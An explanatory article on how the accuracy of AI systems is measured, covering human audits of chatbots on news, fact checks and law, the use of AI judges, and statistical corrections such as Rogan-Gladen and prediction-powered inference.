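Under the strict score, a model fails a family if it gets any of the repeated answers wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and concludes that it still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but that fraction refers to families, not questions. On a single attempt, the best models miss about one prompt in 25 to 50.

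Even the single-attempt score doesn't estimate how often models answer everyday questions correctly, because the makers didn't draw the questions at random. They kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. This probably makes the exam harder than a random selection of equally simple questions.

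The 544 prompts also amount to fewer than 544 independent cases, because a model that misreads one neon sign may well misread a similar one. It is safer to treat the 136 families as the sample. A score of 92.4% then has a 95% Wilson interval from about 87% to 96%. The interval can't correct for how the makers chose the prompts, but it shows that a gap of two or three points between leading models could easily be due to which families happened to be in the exam.

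## What do human audits of AI systems in use find?

The insurer can draw 400 summaries at random because it keeps all 10,000. Outsiders who audit public chatbots can't sample this way, because the companies hold the records of users' conversations. Journalists, fact checkers and researchers instead ask the chatbots their own questions and judge the answers. These answers are real outputs of systems that millions of people use, but it's hard to know how closely the auditors' questions resemble what the public asks.

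### Journalists check answers about the news

One of the largest audits of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasting organisations from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without seeing which assistant had written them.

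The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing and context. They also looked for opinions presented as facts, and for opinions that the assistant had wrongly attributed to their organisation. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

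They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Some mistakes were very basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives 45% as the rate of misrepresentation. This is a loose reading of the result, because the figure includes answers with significant sourcing issues, and an answer that cites no sources may still be entirely true. The 20% figure for accuracy issues is probably closer to what most people mean by misrepresenting the news, although crediting a broadcaster with something it never reported is also misrepresentation.

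Gemini raises the average considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants, which average about 34%. Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing. But it had the fewest significant issues with factual accuracy when direct quotations are excluded, with 94 in 675 answers compared with 135 in 678 for ChatGPT. With quotations included, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of answers.

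The study's design makes its results hard to apply to ordinary use. Every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would do. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. The 45% figure gives each assistant equal weight, however many people use it. The 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions, so they are weaker evidence about other questions than a sample of that size would usually be.

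The broadcasters checked that the journalists had evidence for every significant issue and had classified it correctly. This check protects the assistants from unfair criticism, but it wouldn't find errors the journalists had overlooked. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names prevents the journalists from favouring one company, but they could still judge all the assistants too harshly.

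The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. It's unclear how much of this drop was real improvement. The organisers had to settle the questions for the second test further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. But the first test had used paid versions of three of the four assistants, so the second was probably harder for them.

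The EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the exercise and presented similar results in January 2026. But the EBU's figures describe the free versions of the assistants as they were in mid-2025. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default before the study came out.

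### Fact checkers ask about false claims

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested AI models on harder questions. From February 2026, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact check, they wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, most of the models treated an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real.

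Full Fact's list has 39 entries, 33 from before the charity published its articles and 6 from afterwards. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the list can't be converted into an error rate. The number of entries isn't an exact count of wrong answers either, because four models that made the same mistake about one video share an entry. The list is more useful for comparing models. Grok appears in 23 of the first 33 entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7. If every model received every question, Grok did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on these claims, regardless of how many questions there were.

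OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used a programming interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers see. It also objected that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. The second objection seems important because a model that can't open the link may be guessing from the wording of the question. X did not respond.

Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the chatbot consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them on the Gemini website. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the charity's articles about the claims were already online. Full Fact had already seen models correct themselves by citing those articles, so Google's test can't show what Gemini's users would have read while a claim was still spreading.

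*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from a new benchmark by the charity Full Fact. The charity's staff asked AI models the same 22 ordinary questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to rules on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact calls the results mixed. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics.

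TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many of the errors concerned facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current weekly allowance for some asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

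Checking the arithmetic alone would not have caught one of Gemini's errors. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the answer includes the people who arrived on 1 August.

Asking every day also showed that some models answered inconsistently. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly said 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others. An auditor who asked only once could have marked the same model right or wrong depending on the day. With only 22 questions, the benchmark is better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general.

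### Medical, consumer and official information

BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes a study in which half of the answers that five chatbots gave to evidence-based questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The figure combines the two grades, so a patient can't tell from it how often the advice could do serious harm.

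The consumer organisation Which? also found advice that could cost people money. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, though British residents don't need a visa and so have no legal duty to buy it. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research body, compared chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 questions about British public services with official information, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The ODI found the answers generally accurate but very inconsistent, and some were seriously wrong. Because the ODI tested the chatbots from outside, its results can't show how often a government office using one would mislead the public. Measuring that would require a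 sample of the replies the office had actually sent.

### When the official text was wrong

The ODI's approach works only if the official source is right and up to date. The EU sometimes publishes a law with a mistake and later corrects it in a notice called a corrigendum, but the original stays online. The French version of one directive, for example, required certain records to be kept for "at least one year" until a corrigendum changed this to "at least two years". An auditor who looked up only the original would mark "at least one year" as correct.

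For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) wrote 59 questions about serious corrections to EU law and put them to five language models without giving the models any documents. He chose questions that the original and corrected texts answer differently. The models came from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba and ranged widely in size.

Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the superseded text, 70 matched the corrected one, and 168 matched neither. Of the 127 answers that matched either version, 45% gave the superseded one, with a 95% interval of 31% to 60% after accounting for each question being put to five models. On one question about safety tests for plastics that touch food, all five models said a test was optional, although the corrected law makes it compulsory.

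The rate was higher for corrections to a rule's scope, meaning what or whom it covers (53%, 41 of 77), than for other corrections (32%, 16 of 50). Gracia regards scope changes as the most debatable kind of serious correction, and a reader who doubts that they matter may prefer the second rate.

Gracia then showed the models both texts side by side to test whether they could recognise the right version. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever text came second. When each text carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, those four chose the corrected version in 99–100% of cases. They could evidently use information about which text applied, but lacked it until it was supplied.

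This study is only partly a human audit. An AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and classified the answers, and a law student reviewed six of the answers. Gracia calls this reliance on one AI model the study's main limitation. He also included no questions about passages that had never needed correction, so the results can't show that models do worse on corrected laws than on others. He discloses that he co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool he used.

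The study still shows that two careful human auditors may reach opposite verdicts if they rely on different versions of a source. An answer key can go out of date because the fact has changed, as when a prime minister resigns. A corrigendum instead corrects text that was wrong from the start, but the mistaken version was official and can still be found. Auditors therefore have to record which version of a source decides the answer, and on what date.

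### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The EBU and BBC study and Gracia's both report 45%, but the figures measure different things. In the EBU and BBC study, 45% of all news answers had a significant issue of any kind. In Gracia's, 45% of the answers that matched one of two legal texts were superseded, and this figure excludes more than half of the models' answers.

The choice of what to count can change a result more than the choice of system. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes another example, a study of four chatbots by the American startup Forum AI. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so this was not a human audit. Each row of the table describes one set of answers in two ways.

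| Answers | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| News, all criteria (EBU and BBC) | 45% with a significant issue | 81% with any issue |
| News, general accuracy only (EBU and BBC) | 17% with a significant inaccuracy | 48% with any inaccuracy |
| Elections (The Straits Times) | 36% with a factual error | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or sources |
| Corrected laws (Gracia) | 19% giving the superseded rule | 76% not giving the corrected rule |

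The broader counts aren't necessarily exaggerated, and 76% may be the more relevant figure for a lawyer who needs the current rule, because an answer that matches neither text doesn't help. But comparing one study's narrow count with another's broad one would be meaningless. Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was among those Forum AI tested, said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data. The other three companies did not comment.

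The difficulty of the questions matters about as much. The EBU and BBC list the questions that most and least often led to significant issues, excluding sourcing. The six worst, which include the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and whether Trump was starting a trade war, led to such issues in about 44% of responses on average. The six best, such as where Elon Musk is from, averaged about 15%. An audit that asked only the six worst questions would have reported about three times the rate of one that asked only the six best, for the same assistants in the same weeks.

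Some auditors look for difficult cases on purpose, unlike the EBU and BBC, which did not choose questions to trip the assistants up. Which?'s *Can you trust AI* included a question that wrongly assumed a £25,000 allowance for a type of tax-free savings account, to see whether the tools would notice. The research centre MJRC picked politically sensitive topics in 15 countries for its *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*. Like checking only the insurer's low-confidence summaries, testing difficult cases is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer.

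Even a perfect estimate of that rate would not settle whether people should use the system, because the alternative also makes mistakes. The EBU and BBC, Full Fact and Gracia tested only AI systems. If journalists had written short answers to the same 30 questions and colleagues had rated them by the same five criteria, some answers would presumably have lacked context or a proper source too, but nobody knows whether 5% or 30% would have had significant issues.

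The right comparison is with whatever the AI system replaces. For someone asking about tariffs, that is probably a web search and a news article. For the insurer, it is a summary written by a handler on a normal working day. An expert with unlimited time would be an unfairly high standard in both cases.

The insurer could measure this fairly easily. It could draw 400 human-written summaries at random from similar claims, mix them with the 400 AI summaries, remove anything that reveals the author, and have the same handlers check them all, but never their own. Suppose that 90% of the AI summaries and 95% of the human ones are actually correct. With the error rates from the first section, the handlers would accept about 93% and 96%. They miss four in ten of the bad summaries from both sources, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3, but they would still accept more of the human summaries.

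This holds only if the handlers treat both kinds alike. If they recognise the AI system's style, they may read its summaries more suspiciously, or less suspiciously because the writing is fluent. The samples may also be too small. With 400 summaries of each kind, a gap of 3 points could easily be due to luck, and the insurer would need about 950 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

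## Can an AI judge replace the human auditor?

Handlers who can check 400 summaries may not have time to check 950 of each kind. An AI judge can compare all 10,000 summaries with their files at little cost, which removes the risk of an unlucky sample. But the judge also makes mistakes, and these affect the result.

As with the handlers, a judge's accuracy means little when most outputs are correct. Suppose that the handlers' verdicts are right and that they would accept 93% of the batch, so that a judge that accepted everything unread would be right 93% of the time. Compare it with a judge that has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 40%:

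| | Good summaries | Bad summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 8,835 | 280 | 9,115 |
| Judge rejects | 465 | 420 | 885 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

This judge is right about 9,255 summaries, or 92.55%, slightly fewer than the judge that reads nothing. But it is much more useful, because the handlers will find 420 of the 700 bad summaries if they read the 885 it rejects, compared with about 62 if they read 885 at random.

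For the same reason, real AI judges can look better than they are. When Choi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, 84% of its verdicts were right. But about 80.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

The judge in the table accepts 91.15% of the batch. The insurer can't report this as the system's accuracy, because it leaves out good summaries that the judge rejected and includes bad ones that it missed. If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate, the acceptance rate $q$ is

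$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.9115 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} = 0.93$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate, from the results of an imperfect screening test, how common a disease is. It also works for human auditors. With the handlers' rates from the first section, it gives (0.93 − 0.40)/(0.989 − 0.40), or 90%, which was the system's true accuracy.

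In practice, nobody knows $s$ and $f$ exactly, so the insurer has to calibrate the judge by estimating both rates from summaries that people have labelled. Dividing by the gap between the rates, 0.55 here, magnifies any error in these estimates. If the labelled summaries gave a sensitivity of 93% instead of 95%, the corrected accuracy would be 96.5%. If a judge accepted good and bad summaries at the same rate, the gap would be zero and its verdicts could not be used to estimate accuracy.

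Choi and colleagues worked out how many labels this takes. Suppose that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, and that the insurer labels good and bad summaries in the best proportion. Compared with a direct audit of the same precision, the number of human labels it needs is

$$\frac{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}{(s-f)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{0.0562}{0.3025 \times 0.0651} \approx 2.85$$

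To match 400 direct checks, the insurer would therefore need about 1,140 labels, 975 for good summaries and 165 for bad ones. That total is optimistic, because the handlers don't know which summaries are bad until they have read them. If 7% are bad, they would have to read roughly 2,350 random summaries to find 165. With that many verdicts, they could estimate the accuracy directly, without the judge.

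Choi and colleagues tested real judges by having each of eight models judge the other seven, which makes 56 pairs. The judge saw a question, the answer options and the other model's choice, but not the answer key. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit. GPT-5.5 judging the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reduced the number of labels most, by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 needed four times as many labels as a direct audit, despite its 84% accuracy.

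On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include pictures, none of the 56 pairs saved any labels. GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers there but also 40.2% of incorrect ones.

The cost of running the judge reduces the benefit further. With the best pair, the judge saves money once a human label costs more than about 9 cents, but with the weakest of the six, a label must cost more than $21.55. These calculations overstate the judges' benefit because they leave out the cost of finding incorrect answers to label. They also cover only multiple-choice questions.

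### Using human and AI verdicts together

The Rogan-Gladen correction wastes information. If the handlers label 400 random summaries to calibrate the judge, those labels alone can estimate the share of good summaries with a standard error of 1.28 points. If the insurer uses the labels only to estimate the judge's two rates, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the insurer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

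Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels in a different way:

1. Have the judge assess every output, and average its verdicts.
2. Have people label a random sample of the outputs.
3. Within the sample, calculate the average difference between the human verdict and the judge's.
4. Add this difference to the judge's average.

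With $c_i = 1$ if the handlers accept summary $i$ and $w_i = 1$ if the judge does (0 otherwise), $N$ summaries in the batch and $n$ in the labelled sample $A$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A}(c_i - w_i)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 91.15% of the batch. In the sample of 400, the handlers accept 372 and the judge accepts 364. The average difference is 8/400, or 2 points, so the estimate is 93.15%.

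The method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all the samples the handlers might have drawn. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, point out that this is true even if the judge is biased. The judge may be too lenient or too harsh, but the average difference in a random sample will, on average, match the difference in the whole batch. If a useless judge rejected everything, its average would be zero, the difference would be the handlers' own acceptance rate of 93%, and the estimate would be the same as in a direct audit. (The method corrects the judge only towards the handlers. If they miss four bad summaries in ten, so will the corrected figure.)

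An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The judge in the example disagrees with the handlers on 7.45% of summaries, and these disagreements vary slightly more from sample to sample than the handlers' verdicts do. An auditor using the formula above would therefore need about 455 labels to match the precision of 400 direct checks.

A tuning weight, $\lambda$, solves this problem. The same estimate can be rewritten as the handlers' result plus an adjustment for an unlucky sample:

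$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} c_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} w_i\right)$$

In the example, the judge accepts 91.15% of the batch but 91% of the sample, so the sample is probably slightly worse than the batch, and the estimate should go up by a small amount that depends on the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the insurer ignores the judge, and at $\lambda = 1$ it gets the earlier formula. The best weight is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts (with a small correction if the sample is a large part of the batch). Here the best weight is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 93.07%.

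With the best weight, PPI needs only about 300 labels. The insurer can also use the judge's verdicts as it used the confidence marks, by sampling separately from the summaries the judge accepts and those it rejects.

| How the insurer uses this judge | Human labels needed to match 400 direct checks |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 1,140 |
| PPI with a weight of 1 | about 455 |
| PPI with the best weight | about 300 |
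| Separate samples of accepted and rejected summaries | about 250 |

So Choi and colleagues' mostly negative results are about one way of using a judge. Their overall rates for GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro suggest that PPI with the best weight would have saved about 20% of the labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would have needed about four times as many as a direct audit. (The 20% is rough, because those rates combine its verdicts on seven different models.)

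### What happens with very few labels

The insurer doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from the labelled sample. With a few hundred labels this does little harm, but with 20 the estimate can be badly wrong. In the 23% of samples where the handlers accept all 20, their verdicts don't vary, so the estimated covariance and the weight are both zero. The insurer would ignore the judge, report an accuracy of 100%, and calculate a standard error of zero.

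Even with a good weight, a small sample of human labels gives a poor estimate of how the judge differs from people. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) identifies this as the main source of error when labels are scarce. Having the judge read another 100,000 outputs doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the human sample.

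They suggest learning how a judge's scores relate to human ones from similar tasks, and using labels from the task itself to correct the remaining error. They tried this on pairs of chatbot answers to questions about the 2024 US election, with GPT-5 mini scoring how much the answers in each pair differed. The approach narrowed the confidence intervals considerably when labels were scarce. But they prove that, in large samples, it improves on a well-chosen weight only if the relationship between the scores isn't a straight line. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives two possible scores, and a straight line can always connect two points, so the insurer would gain nothing.

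### How many labels a judge can save

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple rule for the saving. If the judge assesses far more outputs than people label, PPI with the best weight reduces the number of labels by a share equal to the squared correlation between the human and AI verdicts. For a judge that accepts or rejects, this is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-f)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

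For the insurer's judge, it is 0.24, which is why the number of labels drops from 400 to about 300. Chen and colleagues explain that, in large samples, no other unbiased method can do better at estimating an average from randomly chosen labels and the judge's scores.

Weak judges face a stricter limit, which Dorner and colleagues investigated in 2025. A version of it follows from simple counting. Suppose that a judge is right no more often than one that accepts everything, so it makes at least 700 mistakes in the batch of 10,000. The best such judge accepts no bad summaries, and all 700 mistakes are good summaries that it rejects. Its 8,600 acceptances are then all correct, but its 1,400 rejections are half good and half bad, and its verdicts can't tell them apart. The squared correlation is 0.46, so the insurer still needs 54% of the labels. In general, the saving is at most $1 - 1/(2\theta)$,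 which is always less than half. (This assumes that the judge accepts good summaries more readily than bad ones.)

These limits apply when people label a random sample of the whole batch. An auditor who uses the judge to choose which outputs people check can sometimes do better, as the last row of the table shows. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this that lets the auditor stop at any time. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

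If the insurer wants to compare two AI systems, it needs a judge that can tell which system did better on the same claim. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that the number of human labels saved then depends on how strongly the AI judge's score differences between the two systems correlate with the human's. Strictness that lowers both systems' scores equally cancels out. Even a judge that tends to prefer the worse summary can save labels, because the best weight on its scores is then negative.

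### Where judges succeed and fail

AI judges can do well when they have the right answer and only need to recognise it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) studied whether AI models abandon their earlier mistakes when they receive better evidence. AI judges labelled each response as the correct answer, the earlier wrong answer, another wrong answer, or no usable answer. Two judges labelled the same random 20% of the responses and agreed on 94.4% of them (kappa 0.92). Each also agreed closely with labels from a fixed scoring rule in two smaller parts of the study.

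No human checked these labels, so nobody knows how often both judges were wrong. But the fixed rule also made mistakes. In one test, it marked 646 of 800 answers wrong because a source marker followed the answer. When the researchers deleted the marker, the rule marked all 800 correct. A judge that understood the sentence would probably have ignored the marker.

Recognising the right answer is harder in mathematics, where two very different expressions can be equal. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and published the result as Omni-MATH-2. They used two judges, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, to score five models' answers to 4,181 of the problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first only when GPT-5 mini did the scoring.

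The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where neither the problem nor the answer key was faulty. Most of its errors came from treating equivalent answers as different. In one case, it rejected an answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction was simplified.

The 96.4% covers only the cases where the two judges disagreed, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. Extending the mathematicians' findings to all 338 disagreements suggests that Omni-Judge made about 280 mistakes in 4,181 verdicts. It could therefore have judged about 93% of GPT-5's answers correctly, or fewer if both judges sometimes made the same mistake. That was still not good enough to rank the models, partly because its mistakes affected some models more than others. On the hardest problems, it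 scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another almost 4 points higher.

AI judges can also accept wrong answers when they have the answer key. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find exact figures in scanned US Treasury records, some of them very blurry. In one table, the correct amount is $6,679,298,407.45, but a faint 8 looks like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45. Tambi and colleagues report that an AI judge with the answer keys passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by a single digit. The agents made 1,269 failed attempts, so if the judge saw them all, its false-positive rate was only about 2.5%. But the benchmark is meant to catch near misses, and Tambi and colleagues used a short computer program to compare the numbers instead.

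The insurer could do the same for dates and amounts. It would need a judge for questions that have no answer key, such as whether a summary leaves out something important. The judge would have to work from the claim file, as Choi and colleagues' judges had to work from the question, so the 94.4% agreement between judges who knew the answer is weak evidence of how well this judge would do.

### When the choice of judge changes the finding

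Researchers also use AI models to label essays, news reports and medical notes, and then look for patterns in the labels. A model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether those patterns are real. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, demonstrate this with a simulated drug trial in which the true effect of the drug on side effects is 1.0 (on a logarithmic scale). They compare three imaginary labellers:

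| Accuracy | Where the labeller makes mistakes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | At random | 0.62 |
| 93.6% | Mostly misses side effects in patients who took the drug | 0.37 |
| 93.8% | Mostly misses side effects in patients who did not | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives the estimate closest to the truth. The other two make fewer mistakes but concentrate them in one group of patients, which distorts the comparison between the groups.

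Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight AI models in place of the human labellers. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US primary schools. With the original human scores for social studies essays, the programme had an effect of 0.44. With AI scores, the effect was positive but smaller for all eight models, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, did not give the estimate closest to the original.

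The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. In the original labels, it did so by about 24 percentage points. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. The labellers disagreed with one another on 29–66% of the news items.

The human labels in the Russian study came from crowd workers and may contain errors, so the original estimate isn't certain either. Anyone can download the models used, and stronger ones might agree more. But a researcher who had used only one model could not have known that another would reverse the finding. The insurer would run the same risk if it used a judge to compare, say, summaries of water damage claims with summaries of theft claims. To correct for differences in the judge's mistakes between the two, it would need human labels from both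 kinds of claim.

### Preference for a model's own answers

An AI judge may score some systems more favourably than others. Choi and colleagues list several known biases, including sensitivity to an answer's position or format. They also cite Panickssery and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own answers and tend to favour them.

This is a serious problem for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the insurer measures its judge's false-positive rate on another company's summaries and gets 40%, but the judge accepts 60% of the bad summaries written by the insurer's own model. If that model's true accuracy is 93%, the judge will accept 92.55% of its summaries, and the correction, using the 40% rate, will give an accuracy of 95.5%.

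PPI avoids this error if the handlers label a random sample of the same model's summaries, because the difference between their verdicts and the judge's includes the favouritism. Another precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Choi and colleagues never let a model judge itself, and Pagadala and colleagues gave a second model the first judge's own answers to label. Using a different model doesn't remove errors that the models share.

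### Would a better judge solve the problem?

One reply to all this is that the failures come from weak judges and will disappear as models improve. There is good evidence for part of this. GPT-5 mini was right in nearly all the disagreements where Omni-Judge failed, and the strongest judge in Choi and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5, was also in the pair that saved the most labels. Better judges do save more human work, as the formula for $\rho^2$ shows:

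| Judge's sensitivity | Judge's false-positive rate | Labels saved if the system is 93% accurate | Labels saved if the system is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 24% | 6% |
| 99% | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| 95% | 5% | 53% | 14% |
| 99% | 5% | 82% | 46% |

But the systems under audit also improve, which makes judging harder. The best judge in the table saves 82% of the labels when the system is 93% accurate, but only 46% when it is 99% accurate. In the second case, a batch of 10,000 summaries contains 100 bad ones. The judge catches 95 of them but also rejects 99 good ones, so more than half of its rejections are wrong.

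A better judge can't make up for a bad question or answer key. In one Omni-MATH-2 problem, the key listed only some of the solutions and GPT-5 gave a complete answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct, while the weaker Omni-Judge accepted it. Neither judge handled problems that were unsolvable as written. For example, when a question referred to a missing diagram and a model rightly asked for it, the model got no credit.

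The insurer also has to test whether its judge is better. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, it needs about 60 bad summaries, and the judge must reject all of them. The handlers would have to read about 860 random summaries to find that many if 7% are bad, and about 6,000 if only 1% are. They could plant errors instead, though these may be easier to spot. If the insurer then changes the judge or the system that writes the summaries, the old rates may no longer apply, and the handlers will have to label a new sample.

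## What can be said about outputs that nobody checked?

People will never read most of the 10,000 summaries, however the insurer divides the work between handlers and AI judges. By themselves, the labels from its random check establish very little about the rest. Suppose the handlers correctly labelled 372 summaries good and 28 bad, and the insurer assumes nothing about the other 9,600. The batch could then be anywhere from 3.72% accurate, if all of those are bad, to 99.72% accurate, if all of them are good.

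These two figures are identification bounds, the lowest and highest values that the observed labels allow. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for a batch divided into groups. If group $j$ makes up a share $\pi_j$ of the batch, people have checked a share $p_j$ of it, and a share $\mu_j$ of the checked outputs are correct, then the accuracy $\theta$ of the batch satisfies

$$\sum_j \pi_j p_j \mu_j \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \sum_j \pi_j \left(p_j \mu_j + 1 - p_j\right)$$

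The gap between the two ends always equals the share of outputs that nobody checked, which is 96% here. To narrow it to 5 percentage points, the handlers would have to read 9,500 summaries.

The Wilson interval for the same 400 labels is 5 points wide, from 90.1% to 95.1%. It is much narrower because the insurer knows that the computer chose the 400 at random. The labels alone can't rule out that the batch is 99.72% accurate, but it would then contain exactly 28 bad summaries, and the computer would have to have drawn all of them. With random selection, the chance of that is less than 1 in 10³⁹.

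Even then, the insurer has learned about the batch but can't be certain about any one unread summary. The 93% applies to a summary picked at random when nothing else is known about it. If the summary carries a low-confidence mark, 60% is a better figure, and if a handler notices that the file has a missing page, the right figure may be lower still. Each percentage describes a different group that the summary belongs to. To certify the summary, somebody has to compare it with the file.

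### When staff choose what to check

Many companies check whatever looks suspicious instead of sampling at random. Suppose the insurer's staff read all 1,000 low-confidence summaries and a random 100 of the 9,000 high-confidence ones. With the accuracies used earlier, 60% and 97%, they accept 600 of the first group and 97 of the second, or 63.4% of the 1,100 they read. If the insurer treats these 1,100 as a random sample, it will estimate the batch's accuracy at 63.4% when it is actually 93.3%. This error is called verification bias.

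The remedy is to weight the groups as in a stratified sample, which gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 97% = 93.3%. This estimate is less precise than one might expect from 1,100 checks, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 high-confidence summaries. The 95% interval runs from about 88% to 95%, which is wider than the interval from a simple random sample of 400.

Choi and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on this problem in medicine. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for a patient whose screening test was positive, so they often never learn whether patients with negative tests had the disease. This distorts their estimate of the test's accuracy.

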